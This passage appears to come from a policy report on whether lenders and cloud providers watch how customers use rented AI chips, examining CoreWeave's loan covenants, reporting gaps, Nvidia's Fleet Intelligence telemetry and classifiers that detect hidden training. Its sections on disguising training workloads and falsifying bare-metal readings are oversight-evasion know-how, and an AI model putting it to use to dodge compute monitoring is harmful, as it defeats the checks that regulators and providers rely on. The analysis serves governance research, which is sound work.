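| Report on where the month's cash went | Within 5 business days of each monthly payment date |
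| Operating report | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Monthly bank account statements | Within two weeks of the end of each quarter |
| Quarterly accounts | Within 60 days of the end of each of the first three quarters |
| Audited annual accounts | Within 120 days of the end of the year (150 for 2026) |
| Compliance certificate | Within 5 business days of each set of accounts |

The serial numbers let a lender check that the racks in a data hall are the ones it paid for. The vehicle only has to make commercially reasonable efforts to pass on the serial numbers of individual GPUs, and only if it receives a list of them.

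The definition of the operating report doesn't show whether the report includes information about use, though it seems the natural place for it. The definition only refers to a form attached to the agreement and lets the agent approve a different one.

The compliance certificate comes closer to a check on how customers use the chips. A finance officer of the vehicle must certify "compliance with the terms of each Master Services Agreement", the formal name for the customer contracts. The covenant doesn't specify whose compliance. If it means only the vehicle's, the officer is certifying that CoreWeave is delivering what it promised. If it includes the customers', and their contracts forbid misuse, then an officer who knew of serious misuse couldn't honestly sign. The first reading seems more natural, because the certificate's other items are the vehicle's accounts and projected revenue.

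Lenders can also make reasonable requests, through the agent, for any other information about the vehicle's operations or the services it provides. That probably includes whether CoreWeave has received complaints about a customer. The contract can't show whether lenders ever make such requests.

The agent may send people to look at the vehicle's property and financial records, and to talk to its officers and accountants. They can visit as often as is reasonable, but the vehicle pays for only one visit a year unless there has been a default. Duties of confidentiality, including those in contracts with customers, may limit what the officers can tell them. The covenant provides for a visual inspection, which would not show whether a server was preparing a cyberattack or answering customer-service questions.

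Nobody on the lenders' side has to use any of these rights. The agent has no duty to inspect anything, to find out whether the vehicle is keeping its promises, or to verify the figures it receives. It is treated as knowing about a default only after the vehicle or a lender reports it in writing. It may also do other business with CoreWeave and need not disclose what it learns there.

The lenders have appointed a common agent but excused it from monitoring, so they lack the delegated monitor that Diamond describes. Lenders with more than half of the loan can instruct the agent to act if they protect it against the costs. Unless there is a default, a single lender can visit the site only if the agent sends it.

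### Which breaches of the law matter

The vehicle promises to obey the laws that apply to it and its property, except where breaking them wouldn't reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect. CoreWeave's agreement defines this as serious harm to the vehicle's business, assets or finances, to its ability to pay the lenders, or to the lenders' legal rights. Harm to anyone else counts only if it leads to one of these. A cyberattack that cost its victims $10 billion would fall outside the definition if nobody sued the vehicle, no authority intervened and the customer kept paying.

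The promise also covers only the vehicle's own conduct. If a customer uses rented chips to break into a hospital's network, the vehicle hasn't necessarily broken the law.

The duties to report problems have similar gaps. The vehicle must report a breach of a customer contract only if the breach is likely to lead to the contract's termination, suspension or revocation. This clause therefore doesn't require a report if a customer breaks the rules on use and CoreWeave decides to continue the contract. A catch-all clause covers other developments that aren't public, but only if they could be expected to have a material adverse effect.

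Even then, the duty begins only when a senior officer of the vehicle or one of its subsidiaries actually knows about the problem. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, signed the agreement as the vehicle's treasurer. A security engineer at CoreWeave could know about misuse for months without triggering the duty.

Lenders are more likely to hear about misuse if the victims go to court. The vehicle must report a lawsuit if it will probably lose and losing would have a material adverse effect. It defaults if it leaves final judgments of more than $40 million, not counting what insurance covers, unpaid for 60 days, but this may happen years after the misuse.

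Lenders can write covenants that reach beyond the borrower, and this agreement contains one. Under Section 5.09, the vehicle must obey environmental law and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to have its lessees and other occupants of its property obey it. The material adverse effect threshold applies here too. The wording is probably standard text from property lending, since a vehicle that mainly owns servers in other companies' buildings has few occupants to supervise. But the same wording, with computer misuse law in place of environmental law and customers in place of occupants, would be a modest covenant on downstream use.

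Lenders probably ask about pollution but not misuse because pollution stays with the property. It can leave the owner with a clean-up bill and make the site harder to sell, whereas chips that have been misused are as easy to rent out as before.

### Sanctions

Sanctions are the main exception to this relaxed approach. The vehicle may not knowingly use the loan to fund business with a sanctioned person in violation of sanctions, or in any way that would put a lender in violation. Other terms cover the vehicle's general conduct. It stated at signing that it and its directors and officers were complying with sanctions, and it must maintain policies designed to keep them and its staff compliant.

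A breach of any of these promises counts even if it has no material adverse effect. The vehicle is in default immediately if it misuses the loan money or fails to maintain its policies, but it has 30 days to fix a breach of its general duty to obey the law. A vehicle that rented chips to a company on a US sanctions list would probably breach the loan terms even if the company paid its rent on time. So lenders care who the customer is when the law could punish the lenders themselves.

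The sanctions terms reach less far than one might expect, though. They concern economic sanctions and trade embargoes. The places that the agreement lists as under comprehensive sanctions are Cuba, Iran, North Korea and several occupied regions of Ukraine. China isn't among them, so a Chinese company that US export rules bar from buying advanced chips wouldn't count as sanctioned merely because of where it is based. Lawyers could argue about whether a breach of export rules is also a breach of "sanctions" as defined here. If it isn't, only the general duty to obey the law applies, with its threshold. (CoreWeave signed this agreement six months before the US curbs of November 2026, and newer loans may deal with export rules expressly.)

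The vehicle also repeats its direct statement that it complies with sanctions only when it draws money, and the period for doing so ended no later than 30 September 2026. For the remaining five years of the loan, lenders rely mainly on the duty to maintain policies.

### The cost of cutting off a customer

If CoreWeave finds serious misuse by one of the two customers and wants to end that customer's contract, the lenders have something close to a veto. Under Section 6.10, the vehicle may not suspend or end a key contract without written consent from lenders with more than half of the loan, if doing so would reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect. Because only two customer contracts support the loan, permanently losing either one would almost certainly meet that condition.

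Lenders have no similar say when CoreWeave does nothing about a customer's breach. The vehicle needs their consent to waive a serious breach only if the waiver could be expected to have a material adverse effect. If a customer keeps paying, CoreWeave can forgive its misuse without asking anyone.

Replacing a customer can be easier than ending its contract. Under one redacted contract, the vehicle needs the lenders' consent to propose a replacement customer, but they are treated as consenting if they don't object within five business days. Their silence doesn't count as consent when the vehicle wants to end a contract. The vehicle also has consent to propose a replacement if it judges, in good faith, that the replacement is at least as creditworthy as the existing customer. That test doesn't cover how the replacement would use the chips.

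The default terms add to the cost. If a customer contract ends in full before its time, the vehicle is in default and the lenders may demand all their money back. If the contract is suspended "for any reason", the vehicle has 90 days to replace it with a similar contract with a comparable customer. There is no exception for a suspension that prevents a crime, and the clause expressly covers contracts that a court has blocked. (The clause refers to the customer contracts in the plural, so the vehicle might argue that both would have to stop. Lenders would presumably say that one is enough.)

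Lenders who demand repayment before May 2029 can also charge a premium. In the first year after signing, the premium is the present value of the interest they would have earned up to November 2031, which is probably several hundred million dollars on a fully drawn loan. In the second year it is 2% of the amount repaid, or up to $62 million, and in the third year it is 1%. All of this increases $G$, the cost to the owner of cutting off a customer, in the inequality for when monitoring pays.

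A suspension has some consequences well before 90 days have passed. It already counts as a potential default because it would become a full default if left unresolved. The vehicle must report it to the agent within three business days of a senior officer learning of it. While the suspension lasts, the vehicle can't borrow more or distribute profits to CoreWeave.

This reporting duty is probably the most reliable way for lenders to learn of serious misuse. But if CoreWeave finds misuse and tolerates it, the lenders may never know.

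Another clause could discourage CoreWeave from describing misuse as a serious breach. If a customer commits a material breach that gives CoreWeave's vehicle the right to terminate under a particular section of the customer contract, the vehicle must put its spare cash into a locked account. It does this after paying its debts and essential running costs, but before paying CoreWeave most of its management fees or any profits. The cash stays there for as long as the breach continues, even if nobody terminates the contract. Whether misuse would count depends on the customer contracts, which aren't public. If it would, a CoreWeave manager who calls an incident a material breach rather than a minor matter stops those payments to CoreWeave.

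The vehicle could withstand a brief suspension much more easily. A brief suspension might not have a material adverse effect, in which case the vehicle wouldn't need the lenders' consent. If it needed consent and acted without it, it would have 30 days to fix the breach before that became a full default. The vehicle must also hold a reserve covering the next three months' interest and one month's principal, so one missed customer payment needn't cause a missed loan payment.

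The coverage covenant, which requires a ratio of at least 1.35 over three months, could still cause trouble. Suppose that in three months the vehicle earns $270 million after operating costs, half from each customer, and owes $180 million (these figures are invented). If it suspends one customer for a month and loses that month's income, the ratio changes as follows:

$$\frac{270}{180} = 1.50 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{270 - 45}{180} = 1.25$$

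The vehicle now fails the test. CoreWeave can restore the ratio by putting $18 million of new equity into the vehicle, and the agreement allows this fairly often. The customer might still owe that month's rent if its own breach caused the suspension.

So CoreWeave can suspend service in an emergency for days or a few weeks, at a cost. The terms are much harsher if it drops a customer permanently. Cutting off a single user or workload is easier than either, because the customer's contract then arguably continues as before. An owner in this position has good reason to prefer the narrowest response that stops the harm. That is often sensible, but it won't be enough if the customer itself is the problem.

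The lenders might well agree to a termination if they feared that the authorities would otherwise seize the hardware. But they would first have to organise a majority, and the agreement gives them no reason to consider anything besides repayment.

### Insurance

Insurers could in principle do some of the monitoring that lenders don't do, if they can observe how careful a firm is, as Shavell pointed out.

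The vehicle must maintain insurance according to a schedule attached to the agreement and show the agent certificates before each draw. The collateral agent must be first in line for insurance payouts on the equipment. The vehicle's liability policies must also cover the collateral agent, which gives it some protection if it is sued over the project. The insurance terms in the agreement's main text include no condition about how customers use the chips. Lenders check that the policies exist and name the right parties, and that the premiums are paid.

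Property insurance is poorly suited to dealing with misuse. The agreement defines a "casualty event" as one that seriously damages or destroys the equipment or leaves it unfit for its intended use, and misuse normally does none of these. The vehicle must promptly report any damage or loss above $80 million, so lenders would learn of a large fire much sooner than of cyberattacks launched from the same building.

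A liability insurer has more reason than a lender to ask about customers, since it might have to compensate people they harm. But a lender would need to know what the insurer had asked before relying on its judgement, and an insurance certificate doesn't show that.

### Other loans

CoreWeave's March 2026 loan gives lenders weaker protections than the May loan, but CoreWeave would find it even harder to drop a customer under the March loan. The financing vehicle gets all its income from one customer, reportedly Meta, and would have none if CoreWeave ended that contract.

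The August loan suggests that lenders can show little interest even in the collateral. If they lent without valuation terms, as Data Gravity's search of the agreement indicates, they seem unlikely to pay for information about workloads.

The $5 billion loan to xAI is different because the borrower is an AI developer and the collateral includes its own cluster. If that loan contains a promise to obey the law, the promise binds the company that decides what the chips compute. Lenders could therefore ask the developer directly about dangerous uses. If they used their right to take over the cluster after a default, they would also have the same reasons as a cloud provider to check new customers.

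Lawyers expect more loans with remedies of this kind. BCLP, a law firm that advises lenders and borrowers, published the note *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) after Nvidia's August announcement of preliminary agreements to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure. The note predicts that lenders will need clear rights over the revenue account, the collateral and the main contracts. It also recommends cure and step-in rights, which let lenders fix a borrower's breach or take over its position in a contract. CoreWeave's May agreement already requires the vehicle to try to get step-in letters from its data-centre landlords.

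BCLP's note ends with questions for the parties to resolve about where repayment comes from, who bears the risks of power prices and low utilisation, whether lenders can keep the business running if the customer or operator fails, and what will still be valuable when the first chips need replacing. None is about what customers compute. The note does recommend practical access to software and data, which lenders would want so they can keep a cluster running after a failure. That access could also show them more about how the chips are used than inspecting the racks would.

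### Lender dashboards

Some lenders may soon get information much faster than CoreWeave's agreement requires. Hydra Host's *Lender Dashboard* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, describes an online portal for firms that finance GPU servers on the company's platform. The portal was in private testing in April 2026.

According to Hydra Host, a lender with more than $100 million in servers may have only a spreadsheet that the operator emailed the month before to use in its quarterly review. The company also claims that no established lender portal exists for this kind of finance. It has an obvious interest in describing the problem this way, but the CoreWeave timetable makes the description believable, since rack serial numbers can arrive two months after a borrowing and operating reports come four times a year.

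The portal updates every hour. It matches each server to its serial number, so a lender can confirm that the machine it paid for is installed. It shows whether the server is connected, using the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server used for remote management. It also lists the server's specifications, initial stress test results and health check history.

The last group of data covers income, including whether the server is rented, at what price, and a utilisation percentage. The percentage more likely measures how much of the hardware is rented out than how hard the chips are working, because Hydra takes the income data from its billing and provisioning systems.

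A lender with this portal can monitor its collateral without trusting the operator's spreadsheet, although it must trust Hydra. The lender could quickly spot a missing, broken or idle server, which might go unnoticed for weeks with quarterly reports.

Hydra's description of the portal mentions neither the tenant's name nor workload. A billing system presumably records who is paying, so the company could probably add the name without much difficulty if lenders wanted it. If someone rented a server at full price to prepare cyberattacks, the portal as described would show the server as connected, healthy and earning money.

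## What cloud providers can see of their customers' workloads

A cloud provider takes the customer's order, runs the machines and sends the bill, so it knows things that never appear in the lenders' quarterly reports. How much it knows depends largely on which service the customer buys.

A bare-metal customer rents whole physical servers and controls all the software on them, including the operating system. The provider still controls the network, the power supply and usually the small management computer inside each server. A customer who rents a virtual machine has less control, because the provider runs a layer of software beneath the customer's operating system and can take measurements from it. In a hosted model service, the provider runs the AI model itself, so the customer's prompts and the model's outputs pass through the provider's software. A hyperscaler that sells all three services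 may therefore be able to read some customers' prompts while knowing almost nothing about what others are computing.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers already collect, based on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. Its definition of a compute provider excludes hosted models, so its findings concern the rental of machines.

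### Identity and payment

A provider usually holds the customer's name, billing address, contact details and bank or card details, and sometimes a government identity document. It also logs when people use the account, from where, and on what kind of device.

Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. A company that US rules bar from buying chips could also rent through an intermediary whose documents are all genuine. To find the company behind the intermediary, the provider would have to trace who owns and controls its customer, as banks do with high-risk clients. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible for the few customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. (Governments have proposed making such checks compulsory.)

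The access logs are more useful against criminals who break into a legitimate account, since a login from an unfamiliar country is a warning sign. But even a verified identity doesn't show what the customer does with the chips. Confirming that a customer is Meta, for example, gives CoreWeave no information about Meta's users.

The provider can use these records to bill customers and detect fraud. Its privacy policy typically lets it share some of them with other companies to prevent fraud, and with governments that make a valid legal demand. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, so providers have more freedom with records about companies.

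### Chip-hours

To bill its customers, a provider has to know how many chips each one rents and for how long. A customer can fake an address, but Heim and colleagues judged that altering this usage record would be very difficult or impossible.

The record is enough for a rough estimate of how much computing the customer did, a method that Heim and colleagues call compute accounting:

$$C = N \times R \times u \times T$$

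Here $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ is the peak speed of each in operations per second, $u$ is utilisation (the share of that peak the work achieves) and $T$ is the time in seconds. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations a second. The customer keeps them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and achieves 40% utilisation:

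$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 7 \times 10^{25}$$

That is 48 million chip-hours. The bill would be about $113 million at the $2.35 per chip-hour that Data Gravity reported for March 2026, so the provider could hardly overlook this customer.

The bill doesn't include the utilisation $u$, though, so the provider knows only the maximum number of operations, about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ at full utilisation. The actual number would matter under a rule with a threshold, such as US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations while it was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. This customer could have exceeded that threshold only with utilisation of at least 58%, and the provider would have needed hardware readings to find out.

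Even careful estimates of compute can differ a lot. Heim and colleagues wrote that $10^{26}$ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip has a peak rate of $10^{15}$ operations a second, those machines would do about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

Even a better estimate wouldn't show what the compute was used for. The customer's $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations could be one training run for a very large model, a hundred runs for smaller ones, or 100 days of answering questions from the public. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argued that the volume of compute can indicate the scale of an AI project and so its potential risk. That is reasonable if the worry is the development of very powerful models, but it doesn't help much with a customer who uses a few dozen chips to prepare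 cyberattacks, since the customer's bill looks like thousands of others.

Customers can also spread their work across several providers, and each provider then sees only its own share and can't add up the total. Heim and Egan suggested that providers share information about customers who are approaching a threshold. The providers could use cryptographic methods that disclose only whether such a customer is also renting a lot of compute elsewhere.

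A cloud provider can monitor the scale of a customer's compute use through billing records with little new intrusion, because it already collects them for its own purposes. Heim and Egan used this as an argument for monitoring at the cloud provider. However, the provider's duty of confidentiality to its customers may prevent it from showing the records to outsiders.

### Power and network traffic

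Providers track the power use of their clusters and the traffic between machines to keep the service running. A landlord who supplies the electricity can presumably also see the total power draw.

These patterns give some indication of the type of work. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. In each step, the model processes some data (the forward pass), then the software works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and updates the parameters. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much as inference on the same text.

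A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy fairly constantly. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns, but relatively little with the internet. A popular chatbot, by contrast, needs a steady flow of internet traffic. Heim and colleagues expected differences like these to make large training runs recognisable.

Network records also show which outside addresses a machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network from a rented server, its connections go through the provider's equipment. Those connections may be the provider's best chance of noticing the break-in, because the work on the chips could look normal. But encryption normally hides the contents of the traffic, and many legitimate services contact thousands of addresses a day. The provider may need a complaint from the victim to know which connections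 were part of the attack.

### Readings from the chips

GPUs constantly measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings are enough to recognise training. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia GPU and recorded nine standard readings once a second. They used some of the jobs to build a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and tested it on others.

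The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of half-minute stretches of jobs. It recognised 98.9% of training and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. It was also more than 99% accurate on ordinary jobs run on GPU models that were missing from its training data. Collecting the readings didn't measurably slow the chips.

This is a clear advance on the evidence Heim and colleagues had in 2024. The classifiers they cited reached about 95% accuracy at a different task, telling types of AI model apart. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would hold in a working data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Rahman and Tajdari covered more hardware, but they also ran their own jobs, which took about 117 GPU-hours in total, equivalent to 21 seconds on the 20,000-chip cluster in the example.

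None of the tests used more than eight chips on one machine. Larger jobs may be easier to recognise because communication between chips gives a classifier more information, and the classifier did detect nearly all training that ran on several chips. But the tests don't show whether it would do as well on 20,000 chips.

When few of the jobs checked are training, even a low error rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs that customers have described as something other than training, and 100 of them are training. If the published rates held for whole jobs, the classifier would correctly flag 99 jobs and wrongly flag about 303. Only about a quarter of the flagged jobs would be training, and someone would have to investigate all of them. The provider could require stronger evidence before flagging a job, as Rahman and Tajdari suggest a commercial provider would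 prefer, but it would then miss more training.

Customers can make detection harder by disguising their work. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of disguised training. The disguises generally make training slower or more expensive, which matters more to someone training a huge model than a small one.

However accurate this classifier becomes, it can only detect whether a chip is training a model. Most training is legal and harmless, but detecting it is useful if a rule restricts training or if the customer has told the provider that it is doing something else. The classifier is much less useful against cyberattacks, because an AI model that writes attack code is doing inference, just like a customer service chatbot.

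More detailed readings don't solve this. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identified families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy, but the diagnostic tool it used made jobs take more than ten times as long, which no paying customer would accept. WAVE also identified only the kind of model, not what anyone was using it for.

The provider's right to collect these readings depends on its terms of service. Heim and colleagues argued that the terms should clearly explain how the provider collects, stores and uses the readings, some of which could expose details of the customer's data.

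Whether the provider can trust the readings depends on who controls the software. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that a cloud customer doesn't control the operating system its programs run on. That fits a virtual machine, but a bare-metal customer controls the operating system and could stop or falsify the readings. The provider would then have to rely on power draw, network traffic and reports from the server's management computer.

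An outsider who wants to check on the provider has the same problem, because the provider controls everything. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores tests for cases where neither the server nor the chip can be trusted. The tests use changes in how quickly a GPU completes set tasks and accesses its memory as signs of how busy it is.

A physical sensor can monitor a workload without going through the software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test in which a sensor clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 recorded the current 10 million times a second. The test produced 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From power alone, a classifier could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models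 that were not in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly because the chip's power draw drops briefly while it updates the model's parameters.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip. An inspector using their method would need physical access to each machine and would probably have to be on site continuously. The method suits a regulator who suspects that a provider is lying. A lender could in principle negotiate to use it too, but the lenders in CoreWeave's May 2026 loan settled for visual inspections.

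### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Like cloud providers, Nvidia collects readings from GPUs. It announced a monitoring service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia, 2026). The operator installs a small program on its servers that streams readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the service is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. The service can't be used to stop a workload, because the program can't change anything on the server and, according to Nvidia, its chips contain no kill switch.

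Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the program collects from each server. The program records every GPU's serial number, the server's public and private IP addresses, its software versions and the time of its last restart. It also takes repeated readings of power, temperature, memory use, errors, traffic between chips, and the activity of the tensor cores, which do much of the arithmetic in AI work. The list doesn't include code, training data, prompts, outputs or the tenant's name.

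Nvidia's service includes all nine of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, plus others that they expected to improve detection. If it takes readings often enough, it should hold the data needed to work out which machines are training models. Nvidia presents the service as a way to find faulty, overheating or underused chips, and its descriptions don't mention classifying workloads.

The operator's staff see the data on a dashboard. The data is kept for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, but the operator can change this period. The open-source version of the program that Nvidia (2026) published can also send the readings directly to the operator. Nvidia receives the data because it runs the service, and it also collects anonymous fault data from all users to help predict failures.

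Lenders don't receive the data automatically, but the operator can download an inventory of its GPUs and produce reports on whether each chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware (Nvidia offers this check only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips). A lender could ask for these reports under its general right to information. They would probably be a more reliable record of the collateral than the list of GPU serial numbers that CoreWeave's vehicle had to make reasonable efforts to supply.

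Location is harder to verify. Operators assign their own machines to geographical groups, so a group's name doesn't prove where its machines are. An internet address gives a rough indication. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described software that customers could choose to install to show which country a chip is in. According to TechInformed, the software would estimate location partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

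Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary service. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to join. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia later required providers in the region to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, though Nvidia still didn't automatically get location data from every user. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

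eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* explains that operators are to use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia had given neither a timetable nor a method for checking locations.

TecnoAndroid also pointed out that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, because customers can rent it from another country. Nvidia might know that a GPU in Malaysia is genuine, in use and in its expected location without knowing whose work it is running. The provider that rents out the GPU can match it to a customer account, so the provider would have to combine its records with the telemetry to link the activity to a name.

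### Code, data and model outputs

A provider who could read a customer's code, training data and model outputs would learn far more about the workload's purpose. Providers that rent out machines generally design their systems so that they can't keep or inspect this material. Heim and colleagues reviewed terms of service in 2024 and found that providers would not access customer data without permission unless they needed to do so to keep the cluster working or the law compelled them. Large providers also audit which of their employees have had access. Heim and colleagues considered direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable as a routine means of oversight.

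Encryption can make it harder for a cloud provider to break a promise not to look at customers' data. With confidential computing, the chip processes data inside a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. This protects customers from spying and theft, but it also hides any misuse of the chips. The provider can still see the customer's account, chip-hours and network connections.

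The same technology could let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest. For example, a developer might prove that it ran a certain safety test on a model, or that it left a hazardous dataset out of the training data. Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated these methods in working data centres. The methods would also need the customer's cooperation, so a provider would have to make the proof a condition of service.

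In a hosted model service, the provider's software has to process the prompt to run the model, so the provider can also check the prompt and output for signs of misuse that chip telemetry would not show. It might block a request for attack code, or notice that one account has asked for help with the same hospital's network 50 times.

The provider still can't be sure what the customer intends, because a security researcher testing a hospital's defences may ask the same questions as a criminal. Many customers also build their own products on hosted models, so one account may carry prompts from thousands of people whose names the provider doesn't know. Whether the provider may store prompts or have staff read them depends on privacy law and its contract with the customer. A service that promises to delete every prompt immediately can still screen each one as it arrives, but it can't look for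 patterns over several weeks.

The company that hosts the model may be renting the chips. If an AI developer runs its chatbot on a neocloud's bare-metal servers, the developer can read the prompts, while the neocloud can see that the servers are busy but can't read the encrypted traffic.

### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do to combat money laundering. They described four roles and judged how feasible each was with 2024 technology.

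| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeping | Keep records of customers and their use of compute | High, since providers already do it |
| Verifying | Check identities, types of workload and amounts of compute | Likely for large-scale work, but details of code and data remain hidden |
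| Enforcing | Restrict or end access to compute | High for a whole account, but not for a particular model |

Record keeping helps mainly after something has gone wrong, when investigators want to know who rented the machines. Verifying what customers are doing could reveal a problem earlier but takes more effort. Heim and colleagues suggested that the provider first identify which of its clusters are big enough to train an advanced model. It would then ask their users to declare what they are doing, compare the declarations with automatic classifications of the workloads, and follow up on doubtful cases. The telemetry research of 2026 makes the classification step look more practical than it did when they wrote.

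Their plan is more convincing for large training runs than for most of the misuse that could concern a provider. They ignored small customers to limit the cost and the intrusion on privacy, which leaves out anyone who does harm with a modest number of chips, including criminals who use an existing model rather than train one. The plan also assumes that governments would set rules for providers to enforce. Being able to check customers does not by itself give a provider a reason to spend money on doing so.

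A provider's securing role can also conflict with its verifying role, because the better it protects customers' data from everyone, including its own staff, the less it can check for itself. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually let providers do both.

Cutting off a customer's whole account is technically easy because the provider controls the hardware, though its contracts may limit when it can do so. Stopping only the dangerous workload is harder. CoreWeave's loan terms make this much cheaper than dropping the customer, but a provider that rents out bare-metal servers may not be able to tell which of a customer's 20,000 chips are running that workload.

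## Commercial reasons for cloud providers to act or look away

Cloud providers police some kinds of misuse even though no law requires them to. They look hardest for misuse that costs them money, and their response to other misuse depends a good deal on how much the customer pays.

### Misuse that costs the provider money

The most obvious case is fraud. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), customers without a negotiated contract normally pay at the end of each month for the compute they have used. Someone who signed up with a stolen card could therefore run an eight-GPU server for 30 days before CoreWeave tried to charge for it. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the bill would be about $13,500, and CoreWeave would probably never collect it. The customer agreement for Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026) allows it to bill more often than monthly when it suspects fraud.

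Stolen accounts are a related problem. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes criminals who take over a customer's account to use models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's hosted model service. They can sell this access while the account's owner gets the bill. AWS's agreement makes customers responsible for activity in their accounts even if they didn't authorise it, so AWS could insist on payment. But the customer will probably dispute the bill and may leave, so AWS has good reason to catch the thief early.

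Fraud also helps explain the rules on cryptocurrency mining. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the general terms for its cloud customers, bans mining outright. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans it without written permission, although CoreWeave started as a miner. Mining is legal in most places, but it turns compute directly into money, so it is an attractive use for a stolen account.

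Providers also protect the reputation of their networks. If a customer sends spam or probes other companies' systems, those companies may block the provider's internet addresses, which also blocks innocent customers' traffic. CoreWeave forbids customers to run open mail relays and Tor exit nodes, which pass on other people's traffic and hide where it came from. It also forbids conduct likely to provoke an attack on its servers. These incentives work well against noisy attacks on thousands of machines, which bring complaints quickly, but less well against a careful intrusion into one hospital's network, which may bring none.

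Avoiding scandal gives a neocloud only a limited reason to monitor how customers use its compute. When an AI system does harm, news reports usually name the model and its developer, and few readers learn which cloud provider ran it. A hyperscaler faces a greater risk to its reputation because it sells to consumers and governments under a well-known brand.

Hyperscalers also want to keep banks, hospitals and public agencies as customers. These organisations have to show regulators that their suppliers are safe, so they would hesitate to use a provider with a reputation for tolerating criminals. But they hold some of the most confidential data in the cloud, and they don't want the provider to look at it.

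### The cost of inspecting honest customers

Businesses objected strongly to inspection when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a rule that it would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days. The rule also covered customers who used the model through another company's cloud, and it overrode earlier agreements to keep nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic backed away from the rule in September, after businesses complained that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

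Under Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep the records in cloud storage that they control. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic's systems must still be able to check those records for misuse, such as hacking another company, and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company worked on the system with more than 100 customers, as well as AWS, Google and Microsoft. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the models without any retention.

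The customers delayed part of the monitoring by some months and gained control of the records. During those months, Anthropic could screen eligible customers' prompts only as they arrived. At least one regulated customer wanted monitoring on these terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Wells Fargo's security chief, who said the bank had helped shape the safeguards because its industry needed them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who keep the records in their own cloud accounts pay for the storage.

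A neocloud that wanted to inspect rented servers would probably meet more resistance, because bare-metal customers expect the provider not to access the machine at all.

The resistance has a price even if no customer leaves. Suppose the owner in the earlier worked example collects $1 billion a year in rent, and its customers want a 1% discount in return for accepting inspection. The discount costs $10 million a year, twice the $5 million that the owner would spend on the monitoring itself, and the owner pays it whether or not anyone misuses the chips. (These figures are invented too.)

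Customers have another reason to distrust hyperscalers. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) points out that hyperscalers' parent companies supply, buy from, compete with and invest in their own cloud customers, and argues that their range of products gives them a reason to spy on customers' businesses. For example, an AI developer that rents chips from Google also competes with Google's models. If Google asked to look at the developer's training runs for safety reasons, the developer could not easily tell whether Google also had a commercial motive.

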